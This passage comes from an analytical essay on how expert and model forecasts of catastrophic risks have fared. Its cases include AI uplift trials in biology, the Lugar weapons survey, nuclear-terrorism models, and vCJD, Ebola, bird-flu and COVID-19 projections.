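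The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. However, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, because models and people's skill at using them are both improving. The models in the trial are now well over a year old.

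*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a later trial in which people worked on computers instead of in a laboratory. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with a scientific background and programming experience attempted longer coding tasks. The tasks came from seven benchmarks, including the virology test in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Tests like these can collect many answers from each person, so they can detect smaller effects than a trial with nine successes. But they measure knowledge and planning, not whether someone can do the work by hand. Some participants also had experience testing AI models, which most novices lack.

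### From better skills to more harm

After learning the results of the laboratory trial, 65 of the 77 forecasters gave new estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That change is small compared with the disagreement among the forecasters, since the middle half of the original answers ran from 0.005% to 1%.

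A small change makes sense because the trial tested 2025 models, while the question was about 2028, and the forecasters expected AI to become more useful. Their forecasts also covered accidents and attacks by trained scientists, and novices' success has little bearing on those.

Parry and colleagues also asked about hypothetical repeats of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the AI group succeeded and 5% of the internet group, the median forecast was 0.7%, up from 0.3% with no uplift. A fivefold gain in skill thus roughly doubled the risk. The formula for adjusting a base rate offers one explanation. If novices account for a share s of the risk, and AI multiplies their success by k while everything else stays the same, then:

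new risk / old risk = 1 + s × (k − 1)

A rise from 0.3% to 0.7% with k = 5 implies that s is about a third. The forecasters also gave a median of 1.3% for a trial in which half the participants succeeded, a tenfold gain. That implies an s of 37%, which is close to the first estimate. By comparison, graduates and other non-PhDs account for about 30% of the baseline risk in Righetti's model.

The forecasters may instead have thought that novices account for nearly all the risk, but that a fivefold gain on the trial's tasks would only double their chance of completing a whole attack because other obstacles remain. The survey answers fit both views. If the first is right, about two-thirds of the original risk comes from accidents and trained scientists, and measures aimed at novices would not reduce that part. If the second is right, protecting the remaining obstacles would matter most.

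Estimating harm from a trial involves several other judgements, including how long attackers would persist. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, and 84% attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Righetti estimates that only about a third of would-be attackers who put in one month of work would continue for three. A success rate from the trial would therefore be too high for attackers who lose interest, even if they were as able as the participants.

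Another question is whether easier attacks would attract more attackers. In Righetti's model, raising graduates' success in the laboratory to 10% leaves the median below 10,000 expected deaths a year if nothing else changes. Raising the share of graduates who attempt an attack to one in a million leaves it below 33,000. Making both changes takes it above 100,000, because the two factors multiply. A trial can measure graduates' success rate but not how many would attempt an attack. Some of the extra attackers would have used another weapon without AI's help, so an estimate of the total added harm should subtract the damage they would have done with that weapon.

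### Two estimates of the same increase

GovAI's study of computer worms, described earlier, estimated how much harm AI would add by helping more hackers develop elite exploits. It estimated this both directly and from factors. The baseline assumed no further improvement in AI, so comparing against it comes closer to measuring a causal effect than comparing against an overall forecast, which already includes some chance that AI improves.

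The factor model multiplied the number of capable attackers, their willingness to attack and the damage they would do. It implied that the AI would add roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm attack. Respondents' direct estimates of the risk implied a three- to fivefold increase.

These results are in different units, and converting one into the other requires a baseline. If expected damage without the AI is $2 billion a year, a three- to fivefold increase adds $4–8 billion, which matches the factor model. If it is $10 billion, the same increase adds $20–40 billion. The results also differ slightly in scope, because the factor model counts only the first major attack, while one of the direct questions covered the total damage from all worm attacks in 2026. The two approaches agree only in that both give figures in the billions of dollars or more.

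That agreement is still a useful consistency check. If the model had left out something the respondents considered very important, or had multiplied many cautious guesses into a tiny total, their direct answers would probably have been far from its result.

It is much weaker evidence that the estimates are right. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and their answers were not independent of the model. Both approaches also rely on two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, which GovAI estimates caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage. If those figures are three times too high, both estimates could be too high. The respondents also disagreed sharply about some factors, including how willing governments would be to launch such attacks, so the totals may be similar partly because errors cancelled out. A stronger test would be to recruit two separate groups, ask one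 to estimate the factors and the other to estimate only the total, and show neither group the researchers' own figures.

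## How estimates of terrorism and weapons risks turned out

Comparing forecasts with what happened is a better test than checking whether two estimates agree, because both can be wrong. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005) is old enough to test this way. Senator Richard Lugar sent questionnaires to 132 security experts in late 2004 and early 2005. The 85 who replied included former cabinet members, diplomats and weapons scientists. Lugar wanted to draw attention to the spread of dangerous weapons, and he stressed that the survey was not a scientific poll.

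Respondents estimated the probability of four kinds of attack within five years and within ten. The nuclear question covered any attack "involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world", by terrorists or a government. The biological and chemical questions each covered a major terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities". The radiological question covered a terrorist attack affecting a major portion of a city with a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material.

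| Attack | Five years: median | Five years: mean | Ten years: median | Ten years: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

The experts' answers to the ten-year nuclear question ranged from zero to 100%. Of the 79 who answered, one said zero and four said 100%. Those four answers raised the mean from about 25% to 29%. Many people also seem to have answered 50%. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, found that 12% of all the answers about attacks were between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in the ranges on either side. People sometimes say 50% when they mean they have no idea, and for an unlikely event such answers push the mean up.

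### Where the 70% came from

Lugar's most alarming figure was a risk of "as much as 70%" that at least one of the four attacks would happen within ten years. He did not show the calculation, and Booker and colleagues could not reproduce it from the means or medians. But the medians come close if the four risks are independent:

1 − (0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.60) = 67%

The same calculation for five years gives 48%, close to Lugar's figure of 50%. The ten-year means would have given 80%. If the 70% came from this calculation, Lugar compounded the risks despite his own warning that they were not independent and should not simply be compounded.

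If the risks are not independent, the ten-year medians are consistent with any combined risk from 40% to 95%. The combined risk is 40% if the other attacks happen only in futures that also include a dirty bomb, and 95% if no two kinds of attack happen in the same decade. A capable terrorist group would probably raise several of the risks at once, which suggests a combined risk below the 67% calculated by assuming independence.

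The caveats soon disappeared. Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) traced citations of the survey in an appendix and listed a 2005 headline that gave the 70% figure as the chance of a nuclear terrorist act. The survey's mean estimate for a nuclear attack was 29%, which included attacks by governments.

### Did any of the attacks happen?

Booker and colleagues count none of the four kinds of attack since 2005. This is easy to accept for nuclear, biological and radiological attacks, but harder to settle for chemical ones. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, reports that insurgents in Iraq put chlorine cylinders in truck bombs from October 2004 until 2007. The explosions dispersed the gas, which made it ineffective as a weapon. The Islamic State group used chlorine from 2014 and mustard agent in 2015, with no reported deaths. None of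 these looks like a major chemical attack with numerous fatalities, although the truck bombs might qualify if everyone they killed is counted.

The Syrian government used the nerve agent sarin several times, and killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013. These attacks do not count because Lugar asked about terrorists. If he had asked about chemical attacks by anyone, as he did for nuclear ones, these would have counted, and the experts' 30% would look too low instead of too high. A better question would have specified a minimum number of deaths from the chemical itself, which attackers counted, and who would decide disputed cases.

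The survey also asked how many more countries would get nuclear weapons. The median answer was two within five years and four within ten. At most one country, North Korea, did so by 2015, and it carried out its first test in 2006. If new nuclear states appeared independently at an average of four a decade, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing one or none. This forecast therefore looks worse than any of the four about attacks.

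Others had made the same mistake before. An article from the Cato Institute quotes John Kennedy as saying that "ten, fifteen, twenty" countries might have a nuclear capacity by 1964. Five had tested a bomb by the end of that year. Critics of nuclear alarm naturally pick the worst predictions, so their examples do not show how often forecasters were wrong.

### What a quiet decade is worth

A decade without a nuclear attack is only weak evidence against a forecast that gave a 29% chance of one. That forecast still gave a 71% chance of no attack, compared with 99% for a rival forecast of 1%, so the quiet decade favours the rival by 0.99 / 0.71, or about 1.4 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now give the lower one a 58% chance of being right.

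The logarithmic score makes this comparison directly. It is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Brier score, no attack | Log score, no attack | Brier score, attack | Log score, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0.084 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |

The difference between two forecasts' log scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. An attack would have favoured the 29% forecast over the 1% forecast by 29 to 1. About nine decades without an attack would favour the 1% forecast by 20 to 1, assuming that each forecaster gave the same number every decade.

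Booker and colleagues judge the experts more harshly, calling their predictive ability poor. They argue that the vast majority should have given answers below about 10% on the five-year questions to be consistent with four quiet periods in a row. Their own calculations do not justify so firm a verdict. A risk of 15% in each five-year period would still leave a 52% chance that all four are quiet, and a risk of 25% would leave a 32% chance. In another calculation, meant only as an illustration, they treated the spread of answers to the ten-year nuclear question as a starting belief and updated it on the absence of an attack, which lowered the mean from 29.2% to 23.2%.

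Individual answers can be much more clearly wrong than the average. The four experts who were certain of a nuclear attack within ten years were wrong, and the log score gives them an infinite penalty.

Related forecasts add evidence, but less than their number suggests. If the four kinds of attack are independent, the experts' mean ten-year estimates imply a 20% chance that none happens. A forecaster who gave each kind a 1% chance would have put it at 96%, so the absence of all four favours that forecaster by 4.8 to 1. If the risks are as closely linked as possible, the experts' chance of no attack rises to 60%, and the ratio falls to 1.6 to 1.

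Twenty unrelated events would be much more revealing. If each had a 29% chance, about six should happen, and the probability of one or none happening would be below 1%. But it is hard to find 20 events that do not share causes and still test the relevant skill.

### Forecasters with longer records

Intelligence agencies make enough forecasts for this kind of check. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were well calibrated and good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at making this distinction. The analysts' main error was underconfidence. They gave probabilities too close to 50%, especially on harder questions and those that mattered most for policy. For a rare event, a probability too close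 to 50% is too high, so the same habit could produce overestimates like those in Lugar's survey.

The Good Judgment Project, whose data Friedman and colleagues used to test rounding, randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams, then scored everyone on the same questions. Each year's superforecasters generally stayed ahead on new questions, which would not happen by luck alone. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that, on short-range questions, training improved accuracy by 8–12% and selecting superforecasters improved it by 25–40%.

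Tetlock and colleagues looked much further ahead. In 1988 they asked 13 people, and in 1997 another 34, for the probability that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including successful secessions. The researchers chose countries where change was conceivable, because it is easy to predict that a country like Iceland will not build a bomb. They counted people as specialists if the subject was a large part of their professional work, and compared them with other well-educated forecasters. The table shows average Brier scores, along with the score for always predicting no change.

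| Subject | Years ahead | No change | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists were clearly better than non-specialists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at forecasting border changes. Over 25 years, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons and 9% to those that did not. The non-specialists' averages were 52% and 13%. One explanation Tetlock and colleagues consider is that building a bomb depends on engineering that specialists understand, while nobody has comparably good theories of when borders change.

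One popular explanation for the Lugar survey's results is that the people interested in such questions are those inclined to worry. Michael Krepon, who had answered the survey, quoted this suggestion from the scholar Richard Betts in *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009), on the blog Arms Control Wonk. But when Tetlock's specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Worry may still have affected who answered Lugar's survey, but expertise does not always make people exaggerate risks.

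The evidence is thin, however. Only 15 of the forecasters were nuclear specialists, and only three countries acquired nuclear weapons: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The statistical tests treat each country and period as a separate question, although a forecaster who was right about Pakistan over ten years was probably right over 25 as well. Forecasters could also answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The study therefore shows that specialists could pick out the most likely countries, but not whether they could tell a 3% risk from a 0.03% risk.

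The 1997 group also estimated the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat in the next ten years. The nuclear specialists' average was 5% and the non-specialists' was 13%. Eight years later, Lugar's experts averaged 29% for a similar event over the following decade. The panels and wording differed, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 came between the two surveys, but a sixfold difference between two groups of specialists is a reason not to treat either average as the risk. No nuclear attack occurred in either decade. Tetlock and colleagues point out that one nuclear war would have made their best forecasters look worse than the rest, and they recommend the log score to discourage forecasters from underestimating catastrophes.

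### How Bunn and Mueller got such different numbers

Models do not remove the disagreement. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) works through an example that also gives a 29% chance of nuclear terrorism in the following decade, which is a coincidence. The example assumes that two terrorist groups are capable of a nuclear attack and that each has a 30% chance per year of trying to acquire a bomb or the material for one, which gives six attempts a decade. An attempt can involve theft by outsiders, theft by insiders, a black-market purchase or help from a state, and its average chance of success is 20%. If it succeeds, the group has a 40% chance of producing a working bomb, and then a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it.

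chance per attempt = 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 5.6%

chance per decade = 1 − (1 − 0.056)⁶ = 29%

Bunn called these values one plausible set and invited readers to substitute their own. In *The Atomic Terrorist*, by contrast, the political scientist John Mueller (2008) considers the likelihood of success vanishingly small. He describes a long series of independent barriers, such as obtaining highly enriched uranium, recruiting scientists and keeping the whole project secret. In Kwok's summary of Mueller's 2009 book *Atomic Obsession*, a plot has 20 steps, and failure at any one of them ends it.

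Both models multiply the chances of success at each stage, so they can be made comparable. The table uses Bunn's six attempts per decade except where noted.

| Assumptions | Risk per decade |
|---|---|
| Bunn's example | 29% |
| Bunn's example with two attempts instead of six | 11% |
| Bunn's chances of acquiring material and building a bomb, both halved | 8% |
| 20 steps, 87% chance at each | 32% |
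| 20 steps, 70% chance at each | 0.5% |
| 20 steps, 50% chance at each | 1 in 175,000 |
| 20 steps, one-in-three chance at each | 1 in 580 million |

Almost all of the gap comes from the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which is 1 in 18 for Bunn and 1 in 3.5 billion if an attempt must pass 20 steps with a one-in-three chance at each. The number of attempts matters much less. Bunn knew of three to six in the previous 15 years, or two to four per decade, and using that rate instead of six per decade lowers the risk only to between 11% and 21%.

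Treating the barriers as independent repeats the error that Yudkowsky found in forecasts with many stages, because a group that can steal uranium without getting caught probably has money, discipline and skill that would help with the later steps too. Bunn's short list has the opposite weakness, in that it can make the risk look too high. The 40% chance of building a bomb covers many separate tasks, and if there are ten of them, it requires an average success rate of 91% at each. Someone who had to write down all ten might give a lower estimate.

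Bunn also used the model to estimate the effect of better counterterrorism. He calculated that removing a fifth of the groups and cutting the remaining groups' chance of success by 40% would reduce the ten-year risk from 29% to 9.4%. But he mistakenly applied the 40% cut to the annual risk of 3.4% and used the result as the chance of success per attempt. Applying the cut to the correct per-attempt chance of 5.6% gives a ten-year risk of about 15%, so the policy would roughly halve the risk instead of cutting it by two-thirds.

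### How large could the risk have been?

The absence of nuclear terrorism cannot settle the disagreement between Bunn and Mueller. If Bunn's estimate of 3.4% a year were right, there would still be a 50% chance of no attack in 20 years. At the usual 95% confidence level, 20 years without an attack rule out only a constant risk above about 14% a year, or 78% a decade. Every estimate in the table above is below that limit.

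The record counts against forecasters who were nearly certain of an attack and those who expected several new nuclear states within a decade. It also supports giving some weight to specialists on which countries are most likely to build a bomb. But it offers almost no help in choosing between a 10% and a 0.01% chance of nuclear terrorism in the next ten years. Evidence about the steps toward an attack could narrow that range sooner than waiting for one to happen. Investigators can count attempts to buy or steal nuclear material and see how far each one got, and forecasters could predict those numbers in advance.

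## How estimates of epidemic and disease risks turned out

Forecasts of disease are easier to check than forecasts of nuclear terrorism, because the harm usually happens and health authorities count it. In 1996, British scientists had good reason to think that infected beef could kill people, and by April 2020 it was clear that COVID-19 would, but in both cases it was hard to estimate how many people would die.

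### Fifty deaths or 50,000

Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD) is a fatal brain disease that people caught from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Scientists announced the link in March 1996. By then, much of the British population had probably eaten infected beef. In 2000, epidemiologists put the eventual toll between several dozen and 136,000 (Ingham, Agence France-Presse, 2003). *Estimating the human health risk from possible BSE infection* (Ferguson, Ghani and colleagues, 2002) gave a 95% confidence interval of 50 to 50,000 future deaths from infected cattle.

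These ranges were so wide mainly because nobody knew how long the disease takes to appear. Suppose that all the infections happened at once and that 100 people have died ten years later. If incubation periods follow a bell curve with a mean of 12 years and a standard deviation of 3.4, about 28% of the deaths should have happened by then, and the eventual total will be about 360. If the mean is 25 years and the standard deviation is 5, only 0.13% should have happened, and the total will be about 74,000. Waiting helps to tell these possibilities apart, because by year 14 about 260 people would have died in the first case and about 1,000 in the second.

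Ferguson and colleagues also considered the possibility that BSE had spread to sheep. Their worst-case scenario raised the upper limit to 150,000 deaths, which led to the headline "CJD from sheep could kill thousands" on the farming news site FWi. The article did include Neil Ferguson's warning that the team had not tried to estimate the chance that sheep had BSE. The 150,000 figure was therefore an upper limit that applied only if sheep were infected.

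Yearly deaths fell from 28 in 2000 to 20 in 2001 and 17 in 2002. Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues describe how this decline changed their upper limits in *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK*. By February 2025, the National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit (2025) had counted 178 deaths, and no known patient was still alive. The last column is this total minus the earlier deaths.

| Data available | Upper limit for future deaths (95% interval) | Deaths since then |
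|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2000 | about 50,000 | 94 |
| To the end of 2001 | about 7,000 | 74 |
| To the end of 2002 | 540 | 57 |

The best estimate from data to 2002 was 40 further deaths, with a lower limit of 9. The model covered only infections from food, and only in people with the genotype found in every patient tested by then, about 40% of the population. Excluding three people infected by blood transfusion and one with a different genotype leaves 53 deaths to compare with the estimate. *Epidemiological evidence of higher susceptibility to vCJD in the young*, a 2004 study, came closer still, predicting 43 more cases and a total of 172.

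The true number fell within the early intervals, but near the bottom. A best guess at the logarithmic midpoint of the range from 50 to 50,000, about 1,600, would have been 17 times too high. Still, to report a narrower range in 2001, an analyst would have had to assume something about the incubation period that the data could not yet show.

A later forecast had more data but did worse. In 2010, *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic* gave a median of 390 future cases, with a 95% credible interval of 84 to 3,000. By the end of 2009, 167 people had died of the disease, and only 11 have died since. The forecast covers several decades, so it could in principle still come true. But *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) gives about 65 more cases even in a pessimistic scenario, which would bring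 the total since 2009 to 76, still below the lower limit of 84.

The trouble probably came from evidence about people without symptoms. Researchers had tested stored appendixes for the abnormal protein that marks the disease. In 2003, a single positive among 8,318 samples raised Ghani and colleagues' best estimate from 40 to 100 and their upper limit from 540 to 2,600. Larger surveys later found the protein in one appendix in every 2,000 to 4,000, which would mean 15,000 to 30,000 carriers in a population of 60 million. However, researchers also found it in appendixes removed before anyone had documented BSE, and in people born after strict food controls began. Many of the positives may therefore have had nothing to do with infected beef, or may never lead to illness, in which case the larger surveys would not help much in predicting cases.

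Roberts and colleagues now give a 48% chance that Britain will have no more cases, and expect 2.7 on average. When they fitted their model only to cases up to 2006, it predicted 6.8 cases for 2007–2023, but there were 18. That test covered the common genotype, while the forecast of future cases is mostly about other genotypes, for which they had one confirmed case. The average of 2.7 could easily be several times too low, though the risk would still be tiny compared with the fears of 2000.

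### Ebola and projections that change the outcome

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected up to 1.4 million Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 if nothing more was done to stop the epidemic and people did not change their behaviour. The CDC expected about 550,000 reported cases and multiplied them by 2.5 to account for unreported ones. *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases* (Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues, 2014) reported about 13,200 cases in West Africa by November. The final official count was below 29,000.

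The CDC's adjusted projection was about 50 times the official count, which was unadjusted. Its unadjusted projection of 550,000 was about 19 times the count. Neither ratio measures the projection's error, because governments, aid workers and West Africans acted to contain the epidemic. The gap combines the effect of their actions with any error in the model, and we can't separate the two from the final count alone. The unadjusted projection was nearly right if the response prevented 500,000 reported cases, but several times too high if it prevented 50,000.

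A frightening projection can also prompt governments to send help, which can then help make the projection false. That may be the best result it could have, but it makes the projection's accuracy harder to check. If forecasters could always credit the response for a low toll, no projection of disaster could count as exaggerated.

One way to test such a projection is to check whether the epidemic followed it during the first weeks, before new help could have had much effect. An epidemic that doubles every 20 days grows 64-fold in four months, while one that doubles every 30 days grows 16-fold, so a modest error in the growth rate soon produces a large error in the number of cases. Nyenswah and colleagues found evidence that cases in Montserrado County, which had about half of Liberia's total, were already declining by October. That was very soon for a projection published in late September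 to have caused the decline. People had probably begun to change their behaviour without it, which would make the assumption of no change unrealistic from the start.

Even at the time, the data allowed different conclusions. *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* (Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues, 2014) reported that results for Liberia differed between models.

Forecasters can also project what will happen if people do act, as the CDC did when it projected that Liberia's epidemic would nearly end by January if about 70% of patients were in treatment centres or safely isolated by late December. These forecasts are fairer to score because their assumptions can come true. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) cites an analysis of published Ebola forecasts in which only 37% of predictions were between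 half and one and a half times the actual number of deaths. Four of the seven best-case predictions were still too high. A vigorous response doesn't explain those four errors well, because a best case should already assume one.

### Bird flu: 15% or 60%?

In 2005, many health officials feared that H5N1, a strain of bird flu that had killed some of the people it infected, would start to spread easily between humans. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2006) asked experts at a meeting on pandemic flu how likely this was to happen within three years. The median answer was 15% among the 19 medical experts and 60% among the 17 experts from other fields.

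The H5N1 event that the experts were asked about did not happen within the three years. That result favours the medical experts' median of 15% over the estimate of 60%, but only by about two to one (0.85 / 0.40). History gives the lower figure more support. Three flu pandemics in the 20th century suggest a chance of about 9% in three years for all strains together. The experts had reason to go higher than that, because H5N1 was already infecting people, but 60% for one strain required very strong evidence.

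The wording of the question also mattered. A flu pandemic began in the spring of 2009, a few months after the three years ended, but the virus was H1N1. If the survey had asked about any pandemic flu within four years, the same experts would have looked accurate.

Fischhoff (2012), in *Communicating Uncertainty*, suggests that the non-medical experts probably saw the doctors' worry and assumed they thought a pandemic was likely. In fact, the doctors were mainly worried about how bad one would be. Carnegie Mellon University's *U.S. Unlikely To Have Enough Vaccines To Stop Avian Flu Pandemic* (2006) gives their median estimates of worldwide deaths if the virus started to spread as 20 million in the best case and 180 million in the worst. Multiplying these by 15% gives about 3 million to 27 million expected deaths. Fischhoff found no probability in the extensive news coverage of H5N1, so the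 public had to guess it from the experts' tone, as the non-medical experts seem to have done.

### Experts and the public in April 2020

Recchia and colleagues surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 other British adults in April 2020. The experts were epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and one virologist. Everyone answered four questions about the course of COVID-19 up to the end of the year, giving a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

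| | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts whose range held | Public whose range held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

The experts did much better than the public on every question, but their ranges were still far too narrow. The public's ranges were worse, and being good with numbers helped only a little. Among people who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test, 10% to 27% gave ranges that contained the answer.

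Some of the experts' overconfidence may come from the survey itself. It asked for the best guess before the range, the reverse of the order in the IDEA protocol, so the guesses may have anchored the ranges. The researchers also recruited the experts through social media, and most of them probably answered without preparation. Only the number of deaths is an official count. The other three outcomes depend on estimates of the fatality rate made in October 2020, which were uncertain. These problems probably don't explain all of the overconfidence, since the ranges did worst on the number of deaths, the outcome known with the most certainty.

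McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, followed American specialists for longer. Between February and May 2020, 41 experts in modelling infectious disease answered at least one of 13 weekly surveys, with about 19 answering each survey. McAndrew and Reich averaged the experts' probability distributions with equal weight.

In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died of COVID-19, the group's combined forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year. The 90% intervals were wide, with the mid-March interval starting at 6,000 deaths and the one from two weeks later going up to 1.7 million. The actual number was 336,802, which was inside the interval in all five surveys that asked about it. Those five successes are only slightly stronger evidence than one would be, because they all concern the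 same outcome. By comparison, a computer model that the US government was using in late March predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

The group's 90% intervals for the number of cases at the end of the week also contained the truth in all 13 surveys. McAndrew and Reich suggest that the intervals may have been too wide. This is weak evidence, because perfectly calibrated intervals would have a 25% chance of containing the truth all 13 times if the weeks were independent. Recchia and colleagues note that two of the group's 80% intervals in March missed badly. The interval for 29 March went up to 81,500 reported cases, but the country had 139,061, more than 15 of the 18 modellers had considered possible. Both findings can be right, because an outcome can lie outside the middle 80% of a distribution and inside the middle 90%. The 29 March miss would have been worse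 if a few members had not given much higher figures than the rest.

Individual experts did less well. In each of the first five weeks, the typical expert predicted cases less accurately than an "unskilled" forecaster that spread probability evenly between the lowest and highest values any expert gave. Such a forecaster should be easy to beat, although its range did come from the experts. The typical expert did better than it in seven of the last eight weeks.

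Whether people or computer models forecast better depends on what they are forecasting. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes three earlier comparisons, one on flu-like illness and two on COVID-19. People tended to predict cases better than the models in all three, but in the two on COVID-19, people's combined forecasts of deaths were worse than the models' combined forecasts.

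### Checking scenarios against what happened

A group of American researchers set up the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub in December 2020 because nobody could predict vaccination, new variants and government policy many months ahead. In most rounds, the organisers created four scenarios by choosing two uncertain factors, such as how many people would get vaccinated and how easily a variant would spread, and setting a high and a low value for each. Four to nine teams then projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths under each scenario, for periods of three months to a year.

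The CDC's Ebola projection raised the problem that a projection can miss either because its assumptions did not come true or because the model was wrong. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) tried to solve this problem by checking the two separately.

They first checked the assumptions. The 14 published rounds included 28 sets of assumptions about an uncertain factor, and data existed to check 19 of them. In 14 of those 19, the true value was between the low and high assumptions for at least most of the period. But in half the rounds, a variant not anticipated in the scenarios took over, after 22 weeks on average. Publication took about five weeks, so users had roughly four months before the new variant took over. Omicron invalidated one further round before its release.

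To test the models, Howerton and colleagues removed the weeks after an unforeseen variant took over. For the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenarios closest to reality, which left 31% of the original combinations of scenario and week. Even in these favourable conditions, the combined 95% intervals contained the true figure only about 79% of the time. The researchers call this "near target" in their abstract, but the true figure fell outside about one interval in five instead of one in 20. A health official using the projections at the time would have fared worse, because she could not have known which scenario to keep or when to stop trusting the projections.

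Combining models still helped a great deal. A typical single model's 95% intervals contained the true value only 40–42% of the time. The combined projection was the most accurate in 19 of 42 comparisons and among the top three in 39.

The method used to combine projections affects the result. Suppose one model projects 10,000 to 20,000 hospital admissions and another 50,000 to 60,000. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 30,000 to 40,000, a range that is unlikely under both models. Averaging the probabilities, as the hub did after dropping the most extreme values, keeps both original ranges in the combined projection. McAndrew and Reich combined people's forecasts in much the same way, and the results follow a similar pattern.

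| Forecasts | Stated coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| British experts, individually | 75% | 36–57% |
| Hub models, individually (median) | 95% | 40–42% |
| Hub models, combined | 95% | 78–80% |
| American experts, combined (weekly cases) | 90% | 13 of 13 |

The rows differ in subject and difficulty, so they are not a ranking. The individual ranges in both studies were much too narrow. Combining forecasts captures the disagreement between forecasters, which any one forecaster's range leaves out, but it cannot add a possibility that no one considered. That is one reason why even the hub's combined intervals were too narrow.

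The hub's error scores were 39–58% lower than those of a naive model that assumed current levels would continue. They were 41–104% higher than those of forecasts made four weeks ahead, but those forecasts could use much more recent data. The hub's biggest weakness was that it correctly projected only 24% of the increases, the periods when hospitals most need a warning.

Realistic assumptions did not guarantee accurate projections. In the summer of 2021, the scenarios included a realistic range for how easily the Delta variant spread, but the projections missed the timing and size of its wave. Vaccine protection faded faster than expected, and people had become less cautious after a quiet early summer. The projections for the first Omicron wave were much better, partly because South Africa had already provided data on the variant.

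Howerton and colleagues did not test whether the hub correctly estimated the difference between two scenarios, which may matter most to someone choosing a policy. If every projection is 30% too high, the ratio between them can still be right. But only one scenario can come true, so nobody observes the difference. The same problem arose when McAndrew and Reich's experts forecast daily cases in Georgia. Their median forecast was 1,044 if the state continued to loosen restrictions and 487 if it did not, and the actual figure was about 600. McAndrew and Reich count this as a success for the lower forecast, because the state extended its stay-at-home order for people at high risk. A critic could argue that Georgia was already reopening businesses, so 1,044 is the forecast to compare with the actual figure.

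### Tested experts and answers nobody can check

Some estimates of disease are never checked against an outcome. For its study of food-borne disease, WHO needed to know how much of each illness came from food, water, animals and other sources, which few countries measure. It used Cooke's Classical Model to combine estimates from 72 experts in 134 overlapping panels, and tested the experts on 10 to 15 seed questions (ones with known answers) from their own fields.

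On the seed questions, the individual experts were generally less accurate than those in other studies of this kind. Combining a panel's answers with equal weights raised accuracy to an acceptable level but gave wide ranges. Performance weights kept that accuracy and gave narrower ranges. Nobody has since measured the true share of each illness that comes from food worldwide, so the main estimates have not been tested as the vCJD forecasts were.

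### What feedback changed

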